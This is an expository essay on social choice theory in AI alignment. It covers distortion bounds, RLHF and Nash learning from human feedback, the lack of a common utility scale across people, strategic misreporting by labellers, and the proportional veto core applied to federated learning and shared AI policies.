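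Both kinds of lottery can give everyone less expected utility than another possible division would. If a random draw decides whether Dana or Eli divides the 100 hours, the winner takes them all. Before the draw, each has an expected utility of 5, compared with about 7.1 from an equal division, so both would block the lottery in favor of the equal division.

A further vote also avoids comparing utilities. Ana and Ben would choose P by two votes to one, even if Chloe's gain from Q were 400 instead of 4. A majority vote maximises total utility if each person gains or loses the same amount, but otherwise it may not. It also lets Ana and Ben impose P, so Chloe would give up her power to refuse if she agreed in advance to accept the vote.

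### Measuring what rankings lose

Computer scientists have tried to measure how much total utility can be lost by using only rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard measure, distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. We assume that everyone has cardinal utilities but reports only a ranking. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the best available total utility and the total that the rule achieves, across all rankings and all utilities that fit them.

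Suppose half of a group prefers *a* to *b*, the other half prefers *b* to *a*, and a rule picks *a*. Those who prefer *a* may be almost indifferent, with utilities of about 1/2 for both options, while the rest have utilities of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The average utility is then 1/4 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so the distortion is 3. A coin toss would give an average of 1/2 and a distortion of 1.5.

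We can use distortion to choose between P and Q for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose each person's utilities for the two plans add up to 1.

- If the group picks P, the worst case is that Ana and Ben are indifferent and Chloe gets everything from Q. The totals are 1 for P and 2 for Q, so the distortion is 2.
- If the group picks Q, the worst case is that Ana and Ben get everything from P and Chloe is indifferent. The totals are 2.5 for P and 0.5 for Q, so the distortion is 5.
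- A lottery with an 8/13 chance of P does best, with a distortion of 13/9, or about 1.44.

Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that, when each person's utilities add up to 1, to find these worst cases it is enough to consider those in which each person likes their top few options equally and gets nothing from the rest. Every set of utilities for a person is a mixture of such cases, and a mixture can't be worse than the worst of its parts. They use this to compute the lottery with the lowest distortion for any set of rankings.

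Without a limit on people's utilities, distortion has no upper bound, because one person might care a million times more than everyone else. Each bound therefore depends on an assumption about utilities. In the table, *m* is the number of options.

| Assumption about utilities | How the rule chooses | Lowest achievable distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | One option for certain | Grows in proportion to *m*² |
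| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | By lottery | Grows in proportion to √*m* |
| Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 | By lottery | Grows in proportion to √*m* |
| Costs are distances between people and options | One option for certain | 3 |
| Costs are distances between people and options | By lottery | Between 2.11 and 2.75 |

Plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, achieves the *m*² rate. With *m* options, the winner must be the favourite of at least 1/*m* of the people. Each of them must give it a utility of at least 1/*m*, so its average utility is at least 1/*m*². No option can have an average above 1, so the best option's average is at most *m*² times the winner's. The Borda count has unlimited distortion under the same assumption.

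*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) presented the first rule to achieve the √*m* rate. Such rates describe how distortion grows but don't give its exact size. The 2026 work found that when there are only a few options, the exact distortion of several simple lottery rules is much lower than the general bounds suggest, and that the exact figures can change which rule looks best.

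The last two rows assume that every person and option has a position in some space, such as a political spectrum, and that people prefer closer options. The distortion is then the ratio of total distances, and it stays low however many options there are. But adding those distances assumes that a unit of distance is equally bad for everyone.

### Distortion in AI alignment

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to fit one score to each answer, then train the model to produce answers with high scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) how much average utility this method can lose when people disagree.

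They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices are partly random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the utility of *a* minus the utility of *b*, and *β* determines how reliably people choose the answer they like better. When *β* is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99.3 per cent of the time.

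People choose less consistently between answers they like almost equally, so the randomness in their choices gives some, but not complete, information about how strongly they feel. Suppose 20 per cent of people give answer *a* a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80 per cent give *a* 0 and every other answer 0.1. With *β* at 5, every answer, including *a*, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, the data give no sign that *a* differs from the others, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

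By making the smaller utility tiny and adding more answers, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

The guarantee is about 1.08 when *β* is 1, 2.53 when *β* is 5 and 5.00 when *β* is 10. More reliable choices make it worse, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they prefer it.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It trains the model to give a lottery over answers that no other available lottery, including the one with the highest average utility, would beat in more than half of people's comparisons. Small differences in utility affect choices proportionally more than large ones do, so NLHF's lottery can still have lower average utility than the best one, but only by the factor above.

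RLHF can do worse. Developers usually keep the trained model close to an earlier one, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. In their example, almost all comparisons involve an answer that the model can rarely give. The scores of the other two answers depend mainly on how each does against that one, so they may rank the two in the wrong order. With certain other ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the distortion has no limit, even for a fixed *β*.

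Later work has improved some of the bounds. If RLHF isn't required to stay close to an earlier model, it picks the Borda winner. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that Borda's distortion is at most twice the limit above, whereas the earlier bound was the square of the limit. When *β* is 5, this lowers the bound from about 6.4 to about 5.1. They also show that letting a randomly chosen person decide can have a distortion close to the number of options. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a result by Oko and colleagues that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to *β* if developers cap extreme scores and draw both answers in each comparison from the earlier model.

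Brodkey and colleagues consider models that are given the groups a user belongs to. Their method achieves the limit for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and does better in groups whose members share a favourite. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF, which learns one policy for everybody. NLHF did worse for that group than serving coffee at random, which gave 1.12.

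This experiment uses each person's rescaled rating as their utility, so the results depend on treating the same rating from two coffee drinkers as equal utility.

### Why sceptics can reject the measure

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, another outcome would have twice the total utility. Someone who thinks adding Ana's utility to Chloe's is meaningless has no reason to regard this as a loss. The bounds don't answer that objection, because each one relies on a common scale.

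The choice of scale can also decide which outcome has the lower distortion. P had the lower distortion when everyone's utilities for the two plans added up to 1. If Chloe's add up to 3, the distortion is 4 for P and about 2.3 for Q. The rankings are the same either way, so we can't use them to choose Chloe's total. The alignment results also use a common scale, because they assume the same *β* for everyone. If Eli had half of Dana's utilities but twice her *β*, they would make the same choices with the same probabilities.

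However, part of a distortion bound still holds without comparisons between people. Aziz points out that if an outcome achieves at least half of the largest normalised total, no alternative can more than double everybody's utility, because its total would then exceed the largest. That conclusion remains true if we change each person's unit separately. But it requires a meaningful zero for each person, so someone who accepts only ordinal utilities can still reject it.

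Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues give a related guarantee for dividing a budget between projects. In their version of the core, no group with, say, a fifth of the people could use a fifth of the budget to make some members better off and none worse off. They show that a rule can approximate this core to within a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of projects, and that no rule using rankings alone can achieve slower growth.

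Neither guarantee helps Ana, Ben and Chloe choose between P and Q, because both plans are in the core and no alternative could double everyone's utility.

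## Why an AI that learns from people has no common utility scale

An AI that serves several people usually has to learn what they want, either from their behavior or from their choices between possible answers. Both methods yield a number for each person and outcome, but the data do not determine how one person's numbers compare with another's. Developers who add these numbers up have therefore chosen a common scale, sometimes without saying so.

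### What behaviour reveals

Researchers often use a reward function to describe what someone wants. The function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

Suppose such a program has learned that policies P and Q give Dana and Eli the same numbers as before, (6, 2) and (4, 5). Doubling Dana's rewards, like tripling them earlier, makes P's total the largest instead of Q's. But P is still her best policy, and she still makes the same choices between lotteries. Her behaviour therefore fits both versions equally well, and we cannot learn which one to add to Eli's rewards by watching her for longer. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding reward functions for this reason.

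In practice, the program often learns less than this. If it only sees Dana choose P over Q, any two numbers will fit as long as P has the larger one. To determine everything except her zero and unit, it would have to see how she handles risks as well. It must also assume that she is trying to get what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out that people are trying to get what they want least.

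### Consistency as a measure of strength

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone picks answer A over answer B with probability *p*, their reward for A minus their reward for B is the log-odds of that choice, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| How often the person picks A | Odds | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
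| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Suppose Dana picks A 73 per cent of the time and Eli picks B 95 per cent of the time. Adding the rewards inferred from their choices favours B by about 1.9. But Eli may be more consistent because he reads more carefully or knows more about the subject, while Dana may be tired and answering on her phone. From each person's choices, we can infer only the difference in utility multiplied by *β*, that person's reliability. If Eli's *β* is more than about three times Dana's, Dana has the stronger preference, and the total should favour A.

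Using the same *β* for everyone is therefore a convention, much like counting every noticeable improvement equally. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) adopts this convention by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. It describes people whose choices hardly vary as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". But caring strongly is different from being well informed. If Eli is well informed, we have reason to trust his judgement, but that doesn't mean he has more at stake than Dana.

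### Pooling everyone's choices

In RLHF, developers usually fit one set of scores to everyone's pooled choices. This creates the opposite problem, because strong preferences then count for too little even if *β* really is the same for everyone.

In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, and the other 30 per cent prefer B by a larger amount. The table shows what happens as that amount increases.

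| Strength of the 30 per cent's preference for B | Average advantage of A | Share of choices for A | Fitted advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

B has the higher average utility in every row, but A gets the higher fitted score. People who prefer B by 10 units already choose it almost every time, so making their preference ten times as strong barely changes the data.

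Aouad and colleagues work out how much weight each person gets when utilities are linear and the comparisons follow a normal distribution. A person's weight is the variance of their choice, *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the comparisons, where *p* is the probability that they choose one option over the other. The variance is about 0.20 for a choice that someone makes 73 per cent of the time and 0.05 for one they make 95 per cent of the time.

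Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how large the majorities are. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer most people choose also has the higher average utility. In tests on simulated users, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of comparisons. But it would still pick A in the example above, where utilities are not symmetric. The average it is meant to match also depends on everyone having the same *β*.

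The result of pooling can also depend on which answers people compare, because with enough data on every pair, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. Suppose plan P beats plan Q by two votes to one. If we add two reworded versions of Q that everyone ranks just below the original, Q wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that near-copies like these may be common among a chatbot's possible answers.

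The choice of labellers matters too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. The survey lists more explicit alternatives, including MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a reward function for each group and tries to raise the reward of the worst-off group. This rule is easier to see, but developers still have to compare reward levels between groups.

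### Why people exaggerate

Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the system uses the average, the result is 5. The first person can lower the result to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0.

The median prevents this, because it stays at 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0. If people only want the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating, they cannot gain by lying. The median still relies on a common scale, because it treats one person's 6 as equal to another's.

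Even if the system scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, people can exaggerate within that scale. When the options were policies P, Q and no agreement, Q won by 1.67 to 1.40, and Dana contributed 0.67 of Q's total. If she claims Q is worthless to her, Q's total falls to 1 and her favourite, P, wins.

People can exaggerate through their choices too. If Dana knows that the system treats consistency as strength of preference, she can take care to pick A every time. Raising her rate from 73 to 99 per cent increases her apparent preference for A from 1.0 to 4.6, which outweighs Eli's 2.9 for B.

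The core ignores strength of preference, so people gain nothing by exaggerating theirs, but they can still gain by misreporting their rankings. The core for Ana, Ben and Chloe contains P and Q, and each of the following lies changes it.

| Who lies | False claim | Resulting core |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | He prefers the smaller copy to Q | P |
| Chloe | She prefers no agreement to P | Q |
| Ben and Chloe | Both claims | The smaller copy |

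Ben's lie makes it look as if he would join Ana in leaving Q, and Chloe's makes it look as if she would leave P. Either of them can get their favourite plan by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, Ana and Ben run the smaller copy and Chloe goes without, which all three like less than P.

Conitzer and colleagues cite a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite to argue that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes. People may lie less if they do not know how others will vote, but a system's designers often cannot guarantee that people won't know.

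### Averaging values for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of how a system can adopt a common scale. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts. They used about 40 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight each person gave to six objectives. The largest average weights were 0.37 for life years gained per donor and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list.

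Multiplying all of one person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how that person ranks the results, so the researchers had to fix the size of each set of weights. One of their two methods makes the weights add up to 1, and the other makes their squares add up to 1. Both describe the same preferences for a single person, but averaging the weights across people can give different answers depending on the method.

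Suppose Dana cares only about life years and Eli cares equally about the other five objectives. Each objective runs from 0 to 1. A proposed policy would raise life years by 0.3 and lower each of the other objectives by 0.2.

| Scaling method | Eli's weight on each of his objectives | Dana's gain | Eli's loss | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
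| Squares add up to 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.07 |

Averaging leads to accepting the policy under the first method and rejecting it under the second. The second method gives more influence to people who care about many objectives, although nothing in anyone's choices justifies this.

Zilberstein and colleagues call averaging natural because it maximises total welfare over the utilities they elicited. In an appendix, they note that aggregation "requires fixing a common normalization". They average the weights scaled by the second method and say that the first could also work.

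They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested the policy in a simulation based on US data from April to December 2019. The table compares it with the current US policy and a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years.

| Result | Current policy | Most life years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
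| Survival on the waiting list after one year | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant rate within one year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate for people who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles each heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, so we hardly need averaged weights to prefer it. Only someone who cares a lot about distance would object. Choosing between the trained policy and the simple rule is harder, because the trained policy yields fewer life years and slightly fewer transplants overall but more transplants among disadvantaged patients. People who weigh these objectives differently can disagree about which policy is better, and the scaling method helps determine whose view counts for more.

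### When a learned reward contradicts everyone

A reward model can even rank two answers the opposite way from everyone whose preferences it combines. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study methods that choose the reward function with the smallest total error, or loss, on a set of comparisons. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. They explain the problem with an example from Ge and colleagues (2024).

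Each answer has two features, *x* and *y*. An answer is better under principle 1 if its *x* + *y* is larger, and better under principle 2 if its *x* is smaller. We start with answers *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0).

1. Principle 1 ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and principle 2 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. They disagree about every pair.
2. Suppose principle 1 has more weight. The Bradley–Terry loss is then smallest when the reward falls by the same amount from *a* to *b* as from *b* to *c*. The only linear reward that does this depends on *x* alone.
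3. We now add a near-copy of each answer, including *c*′ at (−0.001, 0.002). The copies are so close to the originals that the best reward hardly changes.
4. Both principles prefer *c*′ to *c*, because *c*′ has a larger *x* + *y* and a smaller *x*. But the fitted reward ranks *c*′ below *c*, because it depends almost entirely on *x*.

The disputed comparisons involve large differences between answers, so they largely determine the fit. The comparison that both principles agree on involves a tiny difference, so getting it wrong adds very little to the loss.

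Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily help, because the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are suitably bounded. They rule it out for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all involve differences of the same size, and meet some further assumptions. These results concern specially constructed cases, so we can't infer from them how often real reward models make this mistake.

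The core cannot contain an outcome like *c* if *c*′ is available, because everyone together would block *c*. This guarantee depends on knowing each person's ranking, and an AI that predicts those rankings with a faulty model can get them wrong.

A weighted sum of people's actual utilities also avoids the problem if every weight is positive. If both principles give *c*′ a higher score, so does any such sum. The failure comes from fitting a single simple reward to conflicting choices, so it is not an argument against adding utilities.

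### The case for comparing anyway

Some researchers think an AI should maximise a weighted sum despite these difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critical of this view, trace it to a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the AI and everyone it serves choose consistently between lotteries, in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one lottery to another, the AI does too. The AI must then act as if it were maximising

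*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₙUₙ*,

where *Uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and *wᵢ* is a fixed weight.

Fixed weights can keep an AI from making a series of choices that leaves everyone worse off than another series would. Suppose that on Monday an AI can save either one hour for Dana or ten for Eli, and on Tuesday either ten hours for Dana or one for Eli. Without the AI, neither saves any time. Each option is in that day's core. If the AI helps Dana on Monday and Eli on Tuesday, each saves one hour, although they could have saved ten each. No fixed weights on their hours would lead to both choices, because the first requires Dana's hours to count at least ten times as much as Eli's and the second requires the reverse.

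The core also avoids this waste if Dana and Eli decide about both days together, because they would block the plan that saves each of them only one hour. But an assistant that handles thousands of requests can't know them all in advance, and fixed weights keep its decisions consistent without that knowledge as new requests arrive.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining someone who has an equal chance of becoming each person. But equal weights are meaningful only once everyone's utilities are on a common scale. The theorem also requires people to agree about how likely different outcomes are. Aouad and colleagues cite it as a reason to maximise average utility, but acknowledge that it applies to lotteries, while their own utilities are for outcomes that are certain.

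An AI may know things about people that their choices do not reveal. Suppose it is planning a shared lunch, and Ben and Chloe each choose a menu without peanuts 95 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives both of them a reward difference of 2.9. But if the AI has read their messages, it may know that Ben dislikes the taste and Chloe has a severe allergy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. They accept such comparisons but argue that each needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide.

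Such evidence can support a range of weights like Sen's. If Dana wants peanuts because she likes them, the group only has to agree that Chloe's allergic reaction would be far worse than Dana's disappointment. People would have a reason to exaggerate their hardships too, but a diagnosis is usually easier to check than a rating from 0 to 10.

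## The proportional veto core as a target for a shared AI

Developers could give an AI a version of the core as its target instead of choosing a common scale. The version that researchers have developed furthest for AI is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 as a voting method. It lets every group of people rule out a share of the options roughly equal to the group's share of the population.

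### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Suppose *n* people must choose one of *m* options. A coalition of *s* people may veto ⌈*ms*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The coalition blocks an option *x* if it can use its vetoes to leave only options that all its members prefer to *x*. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

With three people and four options, one person can veto ⌈4/3⌉ − 1 = 1 option, two people together can veto ⌈8/3⌉ − 1 = 2, and all three together can veto 3. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay rank four policies as follows.

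| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Dana | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Eli | *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* |
| Fay | *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* |

- Fay blocks *a*. She prefers the other three policies, and one veto is enough to strike out *a*.
- Dana blocks *d* in the same way, and so could Eli.
- Nobody blocks *b*. Fay prefers *c* and *d*, but she would need two vetoes to strike out the rest. No two people agree on anything better than *b*.
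- Nobody blocks *c* either. Dana prefers *a* and *b*, so she would also need two vetoes. She and Eli agree only that *b* is better, and they would need three vetoes to leave *b* alone on the list.

The proportional veto core is therefore *b* and *c*. Like the ordinary core, it depends only on people's rankings.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example of how the core protects minorities. Of 100 people, 60 rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote picks *a*. But the 40 together have one veto, which they can use to block *a*, and all 100 together block *c* because they all prefer *b*. Only *b* remains. Ianovski and Kondratev think the right answer depends on the setting. If the options are times for a meeting, *b* lets most people attend. If they are candidates for president, *b* would struggle to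 govern because 60 per cent of the public would be opposed.

Moulin proved that the proportional veto core is never empty. Any other rule that bases vetoes only on a coalition's size, and never rules out everything, leaves at least the options in the core. The core can still contain many options. In simulations with random rankings, Ianovski and Kondratev found that ten people choosing from ten options were left with 71 per cent of them on average. With eleven options, they were left with 36 per cent, because each person alone could then veto one option instead of none.

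People can pick a single option by taking turns to strike out their least favourite. In the example with four policies, this leaves *c* if the order is Dana, Eli, Fay, and *b* in the other five orders. To avoid this dependence on order, Ianovski and Kondratev propose veto by consumption. Everyone wears away their least favourite remaining option at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins, which in this example is *b*.

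The proportional veto core differs from the ordinary core because it ignores what people could do by leaving. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's four plans, the ordinary core was P and Q, but the proportional veto core is P and R. Ana can veto Q because it is her worst plan, even though she prefers it to no agreement. Ana and Ben cannot block R, because their hardware no longer counts. But they still own it, so if the AI follows R, they can leave and run their smaller copy. An option in the proportional veto core is therefore guaranteed to be stable only if people cannot leave or have agreed not to.

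### One model for several organisations

Core-based methods entered machine learning through federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. The organisations all receive the same model, so they face the same problem as people who share an AI policy.

Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, defined a core for this setting using utilities. A group of *s* of the *n* participants blocks the current model if, for some other model, *s*/*n* of each member's utility from it is at least their utility from the current one, and strictly more for at least one member. One hospital out of three can therefore block a model only if another would give it more than three times the utility. A model in the core gives every participant at least 1/*n* of the most utility that any model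 could give them.

Multiplying one hospital's utilities by ten does not affect this core, but adding a constant to them does. If a hospital gets 2 from the shared model and 7 from its favourite, it blocks the shared model, because a third of 7 is more than 2. If we add 1 to both numbers, it no longer blocks, because a third of 8 is less than 3. Chaudhury and colleagues define utility as a constant minus the model's prediction error, so their choice of constant affects which models are in the core.

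When utilities are concave, which roughly means that improvements bring diminishing returns, the model with the largest product of utilities is in this core. Dividing each participant's utility from any other model by their utility from the product-maximising one gives *n* ratios that add up to at most *n*. No group of *s* participants can block, because each would need a ratio of at least *n*/*s* and at least one would need more, so their ratios alone would add up to more than *n*.

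In one image-recognition test with three participants, the standard method of averaging their updates gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. CoreFed, the method based on the product, raised the lowest utility to 1.63 and slightly reduced the other two, to 3.17 and 3.32.

When the shared model is a neural network, participants' utilities are generally not concave. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) shows that without concavity we cannot promise everyone any fixed fraction of their best utility. If two participants each benefit only from a narrow range of models, and the ranges do not overlap, every model gives at least one of them nothing.

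They therefore replaced utilities with ranks. There are infinitely many possible models, so they measured sets of models by volume instead of counting them. A coalition of *s* of the *n* people blocks a model if some set of models fills at least 1 − *s*/*n* + ε of the total volume and every member prefers everything in that set to the blocked model. Here ε is a small fraction of the volume, not an amount of utility as in the ε-core. Under very weak assumptions about utilities, at least one model is unblocked for any ε between 0 and 1/*n*. We can prove this by letting people remove models in turn.

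1. Each person removes the part of the remaining volume that they like least. Each part is slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume, so something is left after everyone's turn.
2. Suppose a coalition of *s* people could block one of the remaining models because they all prefer a set *B*. None of them removed anything in *B*, because they would have removed the surviving model first.
3. The set *B* and the parts that the *s* people removed therefore do not overlap. But *B* fills at least 1 − *s*/*n* + ε of the volume, and the removed parts fill almost *s*/*n*. Together they would fill more than the whole, which is impossible.

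### Policies as points in a solid

Alamdari and colleagues applied this result to an AI that acts over time. They describe each policy by how often an AI following it takes each action in each state of the world. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

A person's expected reward is a sum of the frequencies, weighted by the person's rewards for each action in each state. The policies that Dana likes less than a given policy therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. Their share of the total volume serves as that policy's rank. Dana's behaviour does not reveal the zero or unit of her rewards, but the AI does not need to know them because changing either does not move the cut.

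Suppose the AI is always in the same state and can help Dana, Eli or Fay, each of whom wants as much of its time as possible. The polytope is then a triangle, and each corner represents giving all the time to one person. The points where Dana gets more than a share *x* of the time make up a fraction (1 − *x*)² of the triangle's area.

As ε approaches 0, Dana can block a policy if she prefers more than two thirds of the triangle to it, which happens when her share is below about 18 per cent. Dana and Eli together can block a policy if they both prefer more than a third of the triangle to it, which happens when Fay gets more than about 58 per cent. The proportional veto core therefore contains every division that gives each person between 18 and 58 per cent of the AI's time. If nobody got anything without an agreement and every change needed unanimous consent, the ordinary core would allow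 any share from 0 to 100 per cent.

Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm follows the existence proof by letting people remove policies in turn. It finds each cut by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions and estimating the volume on one side. After everyone has had a turn, it picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

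### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested several ways of combining preferences on a simulated inspection service. An AI looks after five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step, the AI can do nothing or inspect one warehouse, which returns that warehouse to normal. Warehouses it does not inspect tend to get worse.

Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses and lost reward when those warehouses had incidents. The experiment multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, so people with similar concerns could have rewards on very different scales. One scenario had five people, each concerned with a different warehouse, and the other had ten, each concerned with a random selection of warehouses. The experiment used 500,000 random policies to estimate how each person would rank any policy, then compared six rules.

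- **Utilitarian:** maximise the sum of rewards.
- **Egalitarian:** make the lowest reward as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
- **80% and 90% approval:** maximise the number of people for whom the policy beats 80 or 90 per cent of all policies.
- **Borda:** add up the policy's ranks across people, measured by volume.
- **Max-quantile:** make the lowest rank that anybody gives the policy as high as possible.

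The table shows averages over ten simulated environments. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
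| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The four rules based on ranks did better than the utilitarian and egalitarian rules on both measures. However, the experiment did not test the proportional veto core, so its results are at most indirect evidence for that core.

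Both measures also compare results between people, which Alamdari and colleagues scaled from 0 for each person's worst policy to 1 for their best. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules were at a disadvantage, because they used rewards multiplied by random factors but were judged on the 0-to-1 scale. If the factors represented real differences in what people had at stake, favouring those with larger factors might have been right. If the factors meant nothing, the utilitarian rule could have used the 0-to-1 scale too, and the experiment does not show how well it would then have done.

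Max-quantile avoids utilities but treats Dana's 90th percentile as equal to Eli's. When many people are involved, it guarantees each person more than the proportional veto core does. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37 per cent of all policies. With 100 people, the proportional veto core protects a single person only from roughly the worst 1 per cent of policies in that person's ranking. It protects large groups with similar views much more: if 70 of the 100 people have the same ranking, the chosen policy must be in roughly their top 30 per cent.

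### Where comparisons return

The algorithm's last step adds up people's rewards. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are dividing the AI's time, and they remove policies in that order. The table shows the smallest share each of them can still receive afterward.

| ε | Dana | Eli | Fay | Still to be allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 21% | 35% | 27% |
| Close to 0 | 18% | 24% | 58% | Almost nothing |

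When ε is 0.1, the sum of rewards determines who gets the remaining 27 per cent. If everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1, every way of allocating it gives the same total. If we double Dana's rewards, she gets all of it and ends up with 44 per cent. Alamdari and colleagues scale everyone's expected rewards from 0 to 1, so this step amounts to using relative utilitarianism to choose among the remaining policies.

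A smaller ε makes the sum matter less and the order matter more. When ε is close to 0, Fay gets more than three times as much time as Dana just because she went last. A random order would give all three the same prospects, although the result would still be unequal.

The group cannot drop the last step without replacing it, because some of the remaining policies may be worse for everyone than others. People could take turns narrowing the remaining policies to their favourites instead of adding rewards, so that later people choose only among policies that earlier ones liked equally. This leads to a Pareto optimal policy without comparing utilities, but it favours whoever chooses first.

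Volume also depends on how the designers describe the AI's actions. Suppose the AI has only two actions, helping Dana and helping Eli. Each person can veto almost half of the possible divisions of its time, so as ε approaches 0, the core narrows to helping each of them 50 per cent of the time. Now suppose the designers list two ways of helping Eli, by email and by chat, which are equally good for him. The polytope changes from a line to a triangle, and most of its area consists of policies that give Eli more time than Dana. In the core, Dana's share *x* now satisfies (1 − *x*)² = 1/2, so it falls to 29 per cent even though nobody's preferences have changed. With ten ways of helping Eli, it falls to 7 per cent.

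The same thing can happen with a short list. If we add "no agreement" to Ana, Ben and Chloe's four plans, each person still has one veto. Ana's last choice is now no agreement instead of Q, so she can no longer block Q. The proportional veto core therefore grows from P and R to P, Q and R.

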